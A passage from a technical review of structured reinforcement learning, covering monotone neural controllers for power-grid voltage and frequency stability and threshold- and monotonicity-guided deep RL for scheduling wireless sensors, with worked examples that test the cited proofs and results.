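| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.30 | 32.35 | 73.91 | 29.11 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.75 | 14.61 | 73.32 | 5.39 | about 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.18 | 12.70 | 59.82 | 6.12 | 57.2% |

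The monotone controller never failed. On the smallest grid it slightly beat a central controller that re-optimised the whole grid at every step, and it took 0.37 milliseconds per decision, compared with 450 for the central controller. The central controller planned with a linear approximation of the grid, while the networks trained on the full nonlinear simulator.

The monotone shape probably also made training safer. Every setting of the weights gives a stable controller, so the grid stays stable during training, which a penalty could not guarantee. But neither voltage study compares the monotone networks with a penalised one or reports how much tuning plain DDPG received, and some of plain DDPG's failures might have disappeared with more tuning.

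### How steep is too steep

Shi and colleagues' proof assumes that the devices adjust continuously, but real controllers act at intervals and can overshoot. Suppose each unit of action moves the voltage by 0.5 per step, and the controller's action is −k times the voltage deviation, with no dead band. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5k. With k = 3, the deviation goes 1, −0.5, 0.25 and shrinks toward zero. With k = 5, it goes 1, −1.5, 2.25 and keeps growing, even though the rule is monotone. The deviation shrinks only if k is below 4.

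Feng and colleagues prove the general version, in which the limit on the slope is inversely proportional to the time between decisions. Inverters typically act thousands of times a second, so the limit rarely matters in practice. But the experiments used one decision per second, and the network design enforces only the downward slope, so the researchers had to check the steepness of each trained policy afterwards. The check also uses the line parameters, which the continuous-time argument did not require.

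*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) built slope limits into the stacked ReLUs from the start. Choosing the best limit for each bus, instead of one cautious limit for all, lowered the average cost by 5.26%, to 18.18% below that of linear control. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes a newer network design that bounds the slope from both sides and accepts several inputs.

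### What the guarantee excludes

In the table, plain DDPG recovers faster than the monotone controller in the runs where DDPG recovers. Feng and colleagues see the monotone controller's slower recovery as a tradeoff for stability. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DDPG's successful runs may be the easy ones, and the paper doesn't give the monotone controller's average over the same runs.

The published standard deviations limit how much this can explain. If both controllers faced the same 500 disturbances, then on the runs that DDPG survived, the monotone controller must have averaged at least 4.0 steps on the 13-bus single-phase grid, about 9 on the 13-bus three-phase grid, and 6.9 on the 123-bus three-phase grid. All three minimums are higher than DDPG's averages, so the monotone controller is slower on those grids. The figures don't settle whether it is also slower on the 123-bus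 single-phase grid. It is still unknown whether any controller could be as fast as DDPG and never fail.

The monotone condition is also stricter than the energy argument requires. In the frequency problem, natural damping contributes −D(ωᵢ − ω*)² to the energy's rate of change, so the energy still drops if the response falls with ω, provided its slope stays above −D. A designer would have to know D to allow such a response, and damping shrinks as inverters replace conventional generators. The monotone condition is cautious partly because it has to hold when D is unknown.

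A stable controller may still perform poorly. A response with a slope of 0.001 satisfies the frequency theorem but does almost nothing, just as never ordering satisfies the bounds in Amazon's problem. Stability here means that the voltage or frequency eventually settles, but it doesn't limit how far the voltage swings first or, as Feng and colleagues point out, how many steps recovery takes.

### Monotone together instead of one by one

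*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the condition for devices that can exchange measurements. The relaxed condition requires only that, between any two voltage patterns, the products of each device's change in action and the change in its own voltage add up to zero or less.

Suppose two devices follow the rules −(2v₁ + v₂) and −(v₁ + 2v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the voltage deviations. If v₁ rises by 1 and v₂ falls by 3, the first device raises its output by 1 even though its own voltage rose, which helps its neighbour. The product of its voltage change and output change is +1, which the old condition would forbid. The second device raises its output by 5, for a product of −15, so the two products sum to −14.

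To build such rules, Yuan and colleagues train a network that is convex in the voltages and use the negative of its gradient as the actions. This limits what the controllers can express, although they say it doesn't. For any two devices, the first's action must respond to the second's voltage exactly as the second's action responds to the first's. For example, the rules −(2v₁ + v₂) and −2v₂ meet the collective condition, but they aren't the negative gradient of any convex function because only the first device uses the other's voltage.

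The test system was a model of the University of California, San Diego microgrid, which has 49 buses and 13 controlled solar generators. The networks learned to copy the solutions of an optimiser that has access to the state of the whole grid. The table shows the cost on one test day.

| Controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| No control | 2.376 |
| Monotone, no communication | 0.772 |
| Communication within five small groups | 0.758 |
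| Communication within two large groups | 0.721 |
| Communication among all 13 devices | 0.699 |
| Optimiser with full information | 0.456 |

Full communication closed about 23% of the gap between the isolated devices and the optimiser. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rest to missing measurements from the uncontrolled buses and to the monotone condition, without separating the two. They stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. The optimiser's actions don't follow a clear downward curve when plotted against the voltage at a single bus. This is the most direct sign that the best decisions don't have the monotone shape, although the optimiser uses information that a local controller doesn't have.

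### The model behind the proof

All of the voltage proofs use a linear approximation that ignores power losses in the lines. Under this approximation, the grid recovers from any starting voltage. For the real, nonlinear equations, Yuan and colleagues claim only that it recovers from starting points close enough to equilibrium, and they leave the size of that neighbourhood to future work. The controllers did recover in every nonlinear simulation that Feng and colleagues ran, which is encouraging, but the proof was meant to replace this kind of evidence. The guarantee from Feng and colleagues also covers only the controlled buses, 14 out of 123 on the larger grid. Yuan and colleagues add that the earlier proofs assume smooth controllers and unlimited reactive power, although stacked ReLUs are not smooth and inverters can supply only so much reactive power. Later work removed both assumptions.

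Primary control leaves the grid at ω*, so later work on frequency tries to restore the nominal value. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) feeds the monotone network an accumulated signal instead of the current deviation, so the response keeps growing until the frequency returns to nominal. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) object that earlier papers assume monotonicity without explaining where it comes from. In their design, the grid and the controller together carry out the steps of an optimisation that shares the work among generators at the lowest cost. The network only applies a strictly increasing change of variable, which can't change which solution is best, so the network can affect how the system reaches that solution but not the solution itself. The design relies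 on a linearised model of the line flows, whereas Cui and colleagues kept the sine.

All of these results depend on finding a suitable energy function. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) identifies this as the main limit of the approach, along with its difficulty in handling several complex constraints at once. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) drops the monotonicity requirement. It separates the network's activation functions from its linear weights and bounds each activation's output by a simple inequality, much as tanh always lies between zero and its input. It uses these bounds to derive a stability condition on the weights, and training alternates between fitting the data and meeting the condition. This can allow controllers that a monotone design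 rules out, but such conditions normally involve the microgrid's equations, so the network may need to be checked again if the grid changes.

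## Scheduling wireless sensors: steering exploration towards threshold decisions

The power-grid controllers must always keep their shape because the stability proof depends on it. A shape can also guide only part of training, which suits problems where theory supports the shape but doesn't fully prove it. *Structure-Enhanced DRL for Optimal Transmission Scheduling* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this with threshold rules for wireless sensors. Its algorithm follows the rules in the first half of training, mainly to choose which actions to try, and ignores them in the second half.

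### Old data and bad connections

Suppose a factory has a sensor on each of N machines, and a central computer estimates every machine's condition from the sensors' reports. There are only M radio channels, fewer than N, so in each time slot the computer decides which sensors transmit and on which channels. The *age* of a sensor's data resets to 1 when a report arrives and grows by one in each slot without a report.

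The age of the data matters because the machines are unstable, so a small deviation grows by itself. If deviations grow by about 41% per slot, slightly faster than in any of the experiments, the expected squared error of the computer's estimate doubles in each slot, and new disturbances add 1. When the sensor's own estimate has an expected squared error of 1, the computer's is 3 at age 1, 7 at age 2, 15 at age 3, 31 at age 4 and 63 at age 5.

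Each sensor's connection on each channel has one of five quality levels, at which 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 1% of reports are lost in the experiments. The qualities change at random in each slot, independently of the past, and the computer knows them before it decides. It tries to minimise the discounted sum of all the sensors' errors. There are 120 ways to assign 3 channels to 6 sensors, 30,240 ways to assign 5 channels to 10 sensors, and about 670 billion ways to assign 10 channels to 20 sensors.

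### Two thresholds

Chen and colleagues define two threshold properties, which resemble the switching rule for queues. Under the *channel property*, if the policy gives channel m to sensor n, it still does so when that connection improves and nothing else changes. Under the *age property*, if sensor n has channel m and its data get older, it keeps channel m or gets a better one.

Both properties are easy to see when only one decision remains. A report succeeds with probability p and brings the next error down to 3, so sending it reduces the expected error by p times the difference between 3 and the error without a report. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 share one channel and both have age 3, so each will have an error of 31 without a report. Sensor 2 has a success rate of 0.90, so its report reduces the expected error by 0.90 × 28 = 25.2. Sensor 1's report would reduce it by 22.4 with a success rate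 of 0.80 and by 26.6 with 0.95, so sensor 1 should get the channel only if its success rate is higher than sensor 2's. If sensor 1 had age 4 instead, its report would reduce the expected error by 48 even with a success rate of 0.80, so it should get the channel.

The proof of the channel property is still short for any number of remaining slots. The first step uses the backward induction from the first section to show that the value of a state never rises when a sensor's data get older. A sensor with older data has a larger error now, and under any schedule its data will be at least as old in the next slot.

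Now suppose sensor i's connection on channel m improves. Any assignment that uses this connection is worth at least as much as before, because a successful report is more likely and leads to a state with a higher value. Every other assignment keeps the same value, because it doesn't use the connection and the next slot's qualities are independent of this one's. So if the best assignment used the connection before, it is still the best. The result holds for any number of sensors and channels.

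The second step depends on that independence. If a good connection now made a good one more likely in the next slot, it would also make waiting more valuable, and the threshold could disappear, as it did for the car charger when prices spiked.

### What theory covers for age

A higher age for sensor 1 changes the value of every option, including the option of serving another sensor. With two sensors on one channel, let τ₁ and τ₂ be the ages, p₁ and p₂ the success rates, and V the average value of the next slot's ages. The advantage of serving sensor 1 over sensor 2 is, apart from the discount factor,

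p₁·V(1, τ₂+1) − p₂·V(τ₁+1, 1) + (p₂ − p₁)·V(τ₁+1, τ₂+1)

V falls as τ₁ rises. If sensor 1 has the better connection, both terms that contain τ₁ have a minus sign, so the advantage of serving it rises with its age. If sensor 2 has the better connection, the last term instead reduces this advantage as sensor 1 ages. The proof then needs one more slot of age on sensor 1 to lower V by at most p₂/(p₂ − p₁) times as much when sensor 2's data are old as when they are fresh.

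Chen and colleagues prove this limit by induction and conclude that the age property holds for two sensors on one channel. But the induction uses the same success rates for the current slot and the next one, while in the actual problem they change. Suppose each sensor's cost is simply its age, both connections are almost always perfect, and sensor 1's success rate has dropped to 0.4 for one slot. The limit is then 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If sensor 2 is fresh, raising sensor 1's next age from 2 to 3 adds a cost of 1, because sensor 1 gets the following turn. If sensor 2 has age 5, it goes first, and sensor 1 incurs the extra unit twice, which adds 1.95 with a discount factor of 0.95. The ratio of these costs is 1.95, which exceeds the limit. The age property may still hold, but the printed proof doesn't establish it for changing connections. The experiments are far from this example, since their success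 rates, between 0.80 and 0.99, allow a ratio of at least 5.2.

With three or more sensors on one channel, the theorem is only asymptotic. If serving a sensor is best at some age, it is also best at a much greater age, but the theorem doesn't specify how much greater. For several channels, Chen and colleagues prove only that if sensor i's data get older and the other channels keep their sensors, sensor i's channel does not go to a previously silent sensor with a worse connection on that channel.

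Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues fault one earlier proof for applying a theorem about single-variable states to states with several variables, and another for comparing only some of the possible actions. The conference version of their work, *Structure-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Transmission Scheduling* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), only conjectured both threshold properties, based on a computed policy for two sensors and one channel.

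### A product of errors has no threshold

According to the paper, its theorems require only that each sensor's reward falls as its data get older and that the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards. Minimising the sum of the ages therefore has the same properties as minimising the sum of the errors.

They also computed the best policy for two sensors on one channel when the cost is the *product* of the two errors. This policy doesn't have the age property, and the limit above shows why. Raising sensor 1's age from 2 to 3 raises its error from 7 to 15. Under a sum, this adds 8 to the immediate cost whatever sensor 2's error is. Under a product, it adds 24 if sensor 2's error is 3 and 248 if it is 31. The cost of one sensor's old data then depends strongly on the other sensor's error, so when sensor 1's data gets older, refreshing sensor 2 can become more urgent.

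The channel property still holds after this change. Its proof requires the value to fall as each age increases, which is also true with a product, and doesn't use the sum. A designer who made this change could keep one of the two rules but would have to give up the other.

### Borrowing the decision from a younger state

The simpler of the two algorithms builds on deep Q-learning. A single network, the *deep Q-network* (DQN), estimates Q for every possible assignment. The controller normally takes the assignment with the highest estimate (the *ordinary choice*) but sometimes picks one at random to explore. *Structure-enhanced DQN* (SE-DQN) keeps the random choices but changes the other decisions.

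For each sensor n, the algorithm lowers that sensor's age by one, changing nothing else in the state, and computes the network's best assignment there. If sensor n has a channel in that younger state, the age property implies that it should have the same channel or a better one in the real state. The algorithm picks between these at random, and the chance of trying a better channel shrinks during training. If sensor n has no channel in the younger state, the property implies nothing about its assignment in the real state, so the algorithm uses the one from the ordinary choice there. It then combines the assignments for all sensors. If two sensors end up on the same channel, it discards the combination and uses the ordinary choice.

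Two sensors share one channel. Sensor 1 has age 4 and a success rate of 0.95, and sensor 2 has age 3 and a success rate of 0.90. Sensor 1 should transmit because its age and success rate are both higher. Suppose a half-trained network gives these estimates.

| Ages of sensors 1 and 2 | Q, serve sensor 1 | Q, serve sensor 2 | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 (the real state) | −90 | −84 | Sensor 2 |
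| 3 and 3 | −60 | −66 | Sensor 1 |
| 4 and 2 | −75 | −80 | Sensor 1 |

In the second row, sensor 1 gets the channel at age 3, so by the age property it should also get it at age 4. This would correct the network's mistake in the real state. In the third row, sensor 2 gets no channel, so the algorithm copies the ordinary choice for sensor 2, which is to give it the channel. Both sensors now have the only channel, which is invalid, so the algorithm falls back on the ordinary choice and sensor 2 transmits.

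This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. The ordinary choice always fills all M channels, and under the printed rule every sensor in it keeps some channel, whether inferred or copied, so no channel is left for the other sensors. Read literally, the rule can swap channels among the sensors that the network has already chosen, but it can never change which sensors transmit. The printed algorithm also has a step that gives unused channels to silent sensors, which could never apply under this reading. The code therefore probably resolves clashes differently, for instance by giving priority to the inferred decision, in which case sensor 1 in the example would transmit.

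### The added loss

SE-DQN also changes the training objective, which is usually the squared error in the Bellman equation. When the controller has followed the inferred action, SE-DQN adds the square of the *action difference* to this error, with equal weight. The action difference is the estimated Q of the inferred action minus that of the ordinary choice. If sensor 1 transmits in the example, the difference is −90 − (−84) = −6. On its own, the added term would raise the estimate for sensor 1 and lower the estimate for sensor 2 until both reached −87.

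The term therefore removes the network's preference for the wrong action without creating one for the right action. A preference for the right action has to come from the observed errors. The term is thus gentler than a penalty that continues to act until the shape holds.

The printed gradient has the wrong sign on this term, so a program that used it would widen the gap instead of closing it. The loss is correct, and most software derives the gradient from the loss, so the experiments were probably unaffected.

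DQN needs one output per assignment, which is infeasible with 670 billion assignments. The second algorithm, SE-DDPG, adds the same structure to DDPG. Its actor outputs one number per sensor, so 20 sensors need only 20 outputs. The M sensors with the highest numbers transmit, and their rank decides which channel each one gets. SE-DDPG modifies the critic's loss and adds a small term to the actor's loss that pulls the actor's outputs towards the inferred action.

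### Three stages, the last one without the shape

Training lasts 300 episodes of 500 slots each. The first 50 episodes use the selection rule described above, which Chen and colleagues call *loose* because it relies on the age property alone. They found both properties hard to satisfy at the start of training.

The next 100 episodes use a *tight* rule, which adds a check on the channel property. The algorithm checks whether the network would still give sensor n the suggested channel if the sensor's connection on that channel were one quality level lower. If so, the algorithm keeps the suggestion; otherwise, it uses the ordinary choice. The tight rule therefore overrides the network less often.

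The last 150 episodes are ordinary DQN or DDPG, with neither the selection rule nor the added loss. Their stated purpose is further exploration, but they are also a safeguard, because the loose stage relies entirely on the age property. That property has the least theoretical support, and it is unproven for several channels, the setting of all the main experiments. If the best policy breaks it in some states, the network can learn this from observed errors in the last stage. Wigmore and colleagues' queueing network cannot do this, because its shape is built in. The store of past records holds 20,000 slots, so 40 episodes into the last stage it contains nothing from the guided stages.

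This protection has limits. By the last stage the network has settled on a policy and random trials are rare, so an early bias may survive because training no longer tries the alternatives. The rule also copies the network's decisions, including wrong ones. If the network wrongly serves sensor 1 at age 3, the rule suggests serving it at age 4 as well. A policy that always serves sensor 1 satisfies both threshold properties, so only the observed errors can rule it out.

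In the experiments, the last 150 episodes barely reduced the error. Chen and colleagues infer that the guided stages had already found nearly optimal policies, but the error would also level off if the policy were stuck near a mediocre solution. They didn't compare this schedule with one that keeps the structure to the end, or try the method on the product problem, where the age property is known not to hold. The argument for dropping the shape is sensible, but these experiments didn't test it.

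*Beyond Freshness and Semantics*, by contrast, permanently bans transmitting in the region where theory rules it out. This does not hurt performance because the theorem covers the whole problem that the paper studies.

*Goal-oriented Transmission Scheduling* (Chen and Liu, 2025) later provided better evidence for temporary guidance. Its training method starts with a stage that forces the sensors with the oldest data to transmit, regardless of connection quality. This greedy rule is optimal only if all sensors have identical connections and their data are old enough, and Chen and Liu call it strictly suboptimal for the general problem. With 40 sensors and 20 channels, the stage lasted 400 of 10,000 episodes. Training with it converged in over 40% fewer episodes than training without it and ended with a lower error. A suboptimal rule can therefore still help at the start of training if it is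 removed early.

### Results by system size

Chen and colleagues tested each system size with four random settings of the machines and connections. The table compares the final policies' errors, calculated from the published averages over 10,000 slots.

| Sensors and channels | Possible assignments | SE-DQN against DQN | SE-DDPG against DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 120 | 9–29% lower | 3–16% lower |
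| 10 and 5 | 30,240 | Neither converged | 8–13% lower in three settings; plain DDPG failed in the fourth |
| 20 and 10 | about 670 billion | No result for either | 12–26% lower |

The researchers summarise the gains as 10% to 25%. They also tested six sensors on two channels, where plain DQN failed to converge in most settings although there are only 30 assignments. This is probably because each sensor is scheduled only every third slot on average. For the fastest machines, the squared error grows about 7.5-fold in three slots, so losing a report adds a large error. Both structured algorithms did better than plain DDPG in the six-sensor tests.

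Using the threshold structure lowered the error where the ordinary method worked, and sometimes made training succeed where the ordinary method failed. But SE-DQN also failed with ten sensors, where the network needs 30,240 outputs even when the threshold structure is known.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the smallest systems that SE-DQN is almost optimal, because DDPG and SE-DDPG perform similarly. In their own results, however, SE-DDPG's error was about 10% lower than SE-DQN's in two of the four settings, so SE-DQN was at least that far from optimal there.

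The headline 50% saving in training time, measured in episodes, comes from SE-DQN on one system with six sensors and three channels. By the same measure, SE-DDPG saved about 30% on one with ten sensors and five channels. The structured algorithms evaluate the network on up to two extra states per sensor in each slot, but this is little work compared with the 128 records in every training step, so the saving in computing time is probably similar. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. In a separate test that minimised the sum of the ages, SE-DQN did about 10% better than DQN.

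Two further tests, with ten sensors, each removed one part of SE-DDPG. Without the loose stage, which uses the age property early in training, training took twice as long to converge but reached a similar error. Without the channel property, which is fully proven, training was about as fast but ended with a noticeably higher error. Neither test separates the effect of the choice of actions from that of the added loss, so it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from better exploration.

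Chen and Liu's 2025 experiments include a second test of SE-DDPG, on new settings with a higher discount factor. Over eight settings with 10 or 20 sensors, plain DDPG converged in three and SE-DDPG in seven. In the three settings where both converged, SE-DDPG's error was 6–14% lower. In every setting where it converged, SE-DDPG had the lowest error of the five methods, one of which was Chen and Liu's own new algorithm. These results support SE-DDPG more strongly than the original tests do, because Chen and Liu had no reason to favour the older method.

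The new algorithm leaves out the age property because it has been proved only for special cases. The older algorithm used it and did better at these sizes, but the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the age property. Convergence also depends heavily on the settings. Plain DDPG converged in all four of the original 20-sensor tests and in none of the new ones. With 30 and 40 sensors, SE-DDPG failed in all eight settings, as did the method from *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which applies the known shape to the critic.

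## Larger wireless systems: shaping the value estimate as well as the policy

Only one of the two threshold rules that guided SE-DQN and SE-DDPG has full theoretical support. The value function's shape is better established. With any number of sensors and channels, older data or a worse connection never raises the expected total reward. An actor-critic method trains its policy using a critic's estimates, so a designer can impose this shape on the critic and leave the actor unrestricted.

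The value function's shape is easier to prove than the policy's because the induction never compares two actions. *Optimal Sampling and Transmission Policy for Information Freshness in Gossip Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of induction for devices that pass updates on to randomly chosen neighbours.

### What a monotone value settles

Krishnamurthy's 2015 tutorial gives the theorem that connects a monotone value function to decisions. A random variable X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every threshold if and only if the average of f(X) is at least that of f(Y) for every increasing function f. So if two actions have the same immediate cost and one makes better states more likely, every monotone value function ranks them correctly, even if its values are inaccurate.

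All assignments in the scheduling problem give the same errors in the current slot, because the errors depend only on the present ages. If two sensors are on each other's best channels, swapping them raises both success rates, so any monotone critic rates the swap as better. But when only one of two sensors can be served, one choice probably leaves sensor 1 fresh and sensor 2 older, and the other does the opposite. Neither state is better in every respect, so monotonicity doesn't rank them.

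Even when the value function is exact and monotone, the policy may not be monotone. In Krishnamurthy's wireless example, a transmitter incurs a penalty for packets left unsent at the deadline. Suppose one slot remains, sending a packet costs 3 and always works, and the penalty is 10 for one unsent packet and 11 for two.

| Packets waiting | Cost of not sending | Cost of sending one | Best action |
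|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | Send |
| 2 | 11 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Don't send |

The transmitter should send when it has one packet but not when it has two, even though both costs rise with the number of packets. If the penalty for two packets were 25, it should send in both cases. Krishnamurthy shows that a convex penalty is enough to guarantee a threshold policy. The tutorial also mentions learning algorithms that impose increasing differences on Q directly. Doing this for sensors would require a theorem about ages that nobody has proved for larger systems.

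A monotone value does give a sensible schedule if it is a sum of separate terms, one per sensor. The best assignment then maximises the sum, over the scheduled sensors, of the success rate times the benefit of fresh data. When one sensor's data get older, its benefit rises, which raises each assignment's sum in proportion to the success rate it gives that sensor. The new best assignment therefore gives the sensor a connection at least as good as before, which is the age property. The channel property also follows, because improving a connection raises the sum only for assignments that use it.

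*A Dual-AoI-based Approach for Optimal Transmission Scheduling in Wireless Monitoring Systems* (2026) approximates the value as a sum over sensors, which is inexact because sensors compete for channels. It proves that the expected cost rises as data get older, then adds up the sensors' separate costs under a randomised schedule and picks the best assignment for that total. This schedule performs better than every randomised one but only approximates the optimum.

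### Two ways to constrain a critic

An older method, from *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions* (2014), stores a value estimate for each state and adjusts the estimates after every observation to keep them monotone. Suppose the estimates at ages 1 to 4 are −10, −20, −30 and −40, and a new observation changes the estimate at age 3 to −15. Age 2 cannot be worth less than age 3, so the algorithm raises the estimate at age 2 from −20 to −15. One observation can correct the estimates for many states, but the method needs a list of all states.

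In *Semantic-aware Transmission Scheduling*, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to DDPG's critic network and left the actor's training unchanged. Their first design builds the shape into the critic, which has a single hidden layer of sigmoid units. The weights from the ages and channel levels to these units can't be negative, and the weights from the units to the output can't be positive. Raising an age or a channel level therefore can't raise Q. (A higher channel level means a worse connection.) After each update, the program sets any weight with the wrong sign to zero.

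According to the paper, separate parts of the network process the state and the action, and the critic then combines their outputs. If it only added them, the same assignment would be best in every state, and the sensors outside it would never transmit. The critic used in the experiments must therefore have joined the two parts earlier, perhaps in the hidden layer.

The second design adds a penalty to an ordinary deep critic. Chen and colleagues tried two versions. The *slope penalty* (their type I) applies when the derivative of Q with respect to an age or channel level is positive, and computing that derivative requires a backward pass through the network. The *step penalty* (type II) raises the age or channel level by one, evaluates the network again and penalizes any increase in Q, so computing it takes only forward passes.

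The step penalty also fits the problem better, because ages and channel levels are whole numbers. Suppose Q is −60 at age 3 and −58 at age 4, but dips to −66 in between. The slope at age 3 is negative, so the slope penalty there is zero, while the step penalty is 2.

With 20 sensors and 10 channels, the state has 220 entries. For a given assignment, only the 20 ages and the 10 connections in use can affect Q. For each record, the algorithm draws two of these 30 entries and adds their penalties to the squared Bellman error. The penalty has no adjustable weight, and its strength relative to the Bellman term depends on the units of cost. If every cost were ten times as large, the Bellman term would grow a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold.

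Chen and colleagues proved that Q falls when a connection in use gets worse and doesn't change when an unused one does. Both designs omit the second part, which the channel property depends on. Suppose sensor 1's connection improves, and the critic's estimate for serving sensor 1 rises from −50 to −48 while its estimate for serving sensor 2 rises from −52 to −45. This critic is monotone, but sensor 1 loses the channel because its connection improved.

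### Which critic won at which size

With 6 sensors and 3 channels, the built-in critic's average error was 15% lower than that of either penalised critic, and plain DDPG failed to converge. However, all the critics in this test had one hidden layer. Plain DDPG had handled systems of this size in the earlier threshold experiments, so the shallow critic probably caused its failure. Deeper penalised critics might also have matched the built-in critic.

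With 14 sensors and 7 channels, the built-in critic still had one hidden layer and failed to converge, while the other critics had three hidden layers. Both penalties cut the error by about 30% compared with plain DDPG. The slope penalty reduced the number of training episodes by about 15%, and the step penalty by about 50%.

With 20 sensors and 10 channels, the step penalty cut the error by up to 27%. Each episode took 13% longer, but total training time fell by over 30%. The penalised method also converged in two settings where plain DDPG failed.

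These results are stronger evidence against using one hidden layer than against building the known shape into the network. Chen and colleagues chose a shallow network because they considered deep lattice networks too complex and computationally demanding for large inputs. They didn't try stacking several layers of non-negative weights, an approach that worked for the queueing policies.

Chen and Liu's later comparison, in which SE-DDPG outperformed plain DDPG, suggests a smaller gain in accuracy from the step penalty but confirms the gain in reliability. Training with the step penalty converged in all eight settings with 10 or 20 sensors, while SE-DDPG converged in seven. The step penalty's error was only 3–9% lower than plain DDPG's where both converged, and SE-DDPG's error was 3–11% lower than the step penalty's. Constraining the critic was thus about as reliable as guiding the policy,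 but somewhat less accurate.

### SUDO-DRL and its convexity theorem

Chen's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Structure-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networked Control*, presents the threshold rules and the monotone critic as the first two steps of a programme. The third step is SUDO-DRL ("structure-guided unified dual on-off policy" deep reinforcement learning), which Chen and Liu published in January 2025. It adds a store of selected past experience to PPO, which trains on fresh experience. It shapes both the policy and value networks and is intended for systems where DDPG fails.

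PPO's critic estimates the state value V, not Q. Chen and Liu work with costs, so a higher V is worse. Their result is that V never falls when a connection gets worse. The printed proof compares the better and worse states under the action that is best in the better state, which doesn't establish the result. The same inequality holds for every action, so using the action that is best in the worse state repairs the proof.

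They also claim that V is convex in the age of a sensor's data, meaning that each extra slot of age adds at least as much cost as the one before. For two sensors on one channel, the theorem requires only that the cost itself is convex. For larger systems, the theorem is asymptotic and compares a small age with much larger ones.

A small case contradicts the two-sensor theorem. Suppose reports always get through, the discount factor is 0.95, and the errors at ages 1 to 5 are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, as in the previous case. Sensor 2's data have age 3. The scheduler should serve the older sensor first and then alternate, which keeps the total error at its minimum of 10 from the third slot onwards. The table shows how much V rises with each extra slot of age on sensor 1.

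| Change in sensor 1's age | Extra error now | Extra error next slot, discounted | Rise in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 to 3 | 8 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| 3 to 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 to 5 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The increase in V falls from 23.2 to 16, so V is not convex. While sensor 1 is the fresher one, it waits, and extra age adds to V in both slots. Once it is the older one, it transmits first, and extra age adds to V only in the current slot. The same drop occurs however old both sensors' data are, and a small enough loss rate wouldn't remove it. The printed proof fails when the best assignment changes between the ages it compares.

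Chen and Liu acknowledge that some of their properties hold only in special cases, and say they use them as guidance. But their penalty tests three consecutive ages, which the asymptotic theorem doesn't cover, so the penalty pushes the critic away from the true value near the ages where the best decision changes.

### Three scores and what they control

After each episode of 128 slots, SUDO-DRL draws 50 states from it and makes four checks of each kind around every state. The checks produce three scores out of 100.

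- *Critic monotonicity* is the share of checks in which V does not fall when an age rises by one or a connection gets one level worse.
- *Critic convexity* is the share in which V at an age is at most the average of V at the ages just above and below.
- *Actor monotonicity* is the share in which a scheduled sensor keeps its channel when its connection there improves by one level.

The critic's loss is the squared Bellman error plus the average size of the violations in the first two kinds of check. The actor's loss contains no such penalty. The third score can't enter the actor's loss directly because it depends on the assignment, which a separate step produces from the actor's continuous outputs.

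SUDO-DRL also uses the scores to choose which experience to keep. V is the expected cost under the current policy, so training it on records of an older policy's choices introduces bias. DDPG has less of this problem because its critic takes the action as an input. To limit the bias, SUDO-DRL stores an episode only if each of its three scores is at least that score's average over the previous 50 episodes. Both networks then train on fresh and stored records together.

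A stored record's priority is the sum of its three scores, multiplied by 0.95 for each place further back it is in the store. A record with scores of 100, 100 and 90 totals 290, and one with scores of 100, 80 and 60 totals 240. If the first record is four places older, it has the lower priority. Recency therefore usually matters more than the scores. In the 40-sensor test, all three scores were at or near their maximum after about 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes, so they hardly distinguished one record from another after that.

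The selection rule also has a weakness. A stored record contains a state, an action, a cost and a next state, all of which are correct regardless of the critic at the time. Two of the three scores measure the critic, so they don't indicate whether the episode's actions were good. The third measures the policy, but PPO's policy is random during training, so a sensor can lose its channel between two draws by chance. That score therefore also rises when the policy becomes less random.

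### Results up to 40 sensors

Chen and Liu tested four random settings at each of four sizes. The table compares average errors over 20,000 slots.

| Sensors and channels | SUDO-DRL against PPO | Average of the four settings | SUDO-DRL against DDPG with the step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 22–38% lower | 30% lower | From equal to 6% higher |
| 20 and 10 | 18–43% lower | 31% lower | From 5% lower to equal |
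| 30 and 15 | 22–42% lower | 35% lower | Penalised DDPG failed |
| 40 and 20 | 23–32% lower | 27% lower | Penalised DDPG failed |

The paper reports that the gain over PPO is 25–40%, with a maximum of 45%, and that it grows with system size. In these figures, the gain is large at every size but does not grow steadily, and the largest reduction is 43%.

With up to 20 sensors, SUDO-DRL performed about as well as DDPG with a penalised critic, a much simpler method. SUDO-DRL's advantage is that it still works with 30 and 40 sensors. Plain PPO also converged in all 16 settings without using any known shape, so the ability to handle large systems probably comes from how PPO trains. But PPO was less accurate, with 24–45% higher error than plain DDPG in the three 10-sensor settings where DDPG converged.

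### Structure or mixture

SUDO-DRL differs from PPO in its critic penalties, its store of past experience, the scores it uses to select from that store, and a first stage that forces the sensors with the oldest data to transmit. Chen and Liu tested the effect of removing only the first stage. The 40% saving in training time comes from that test, although the paper's summary presents it as a gain over state-of-the-art methods.

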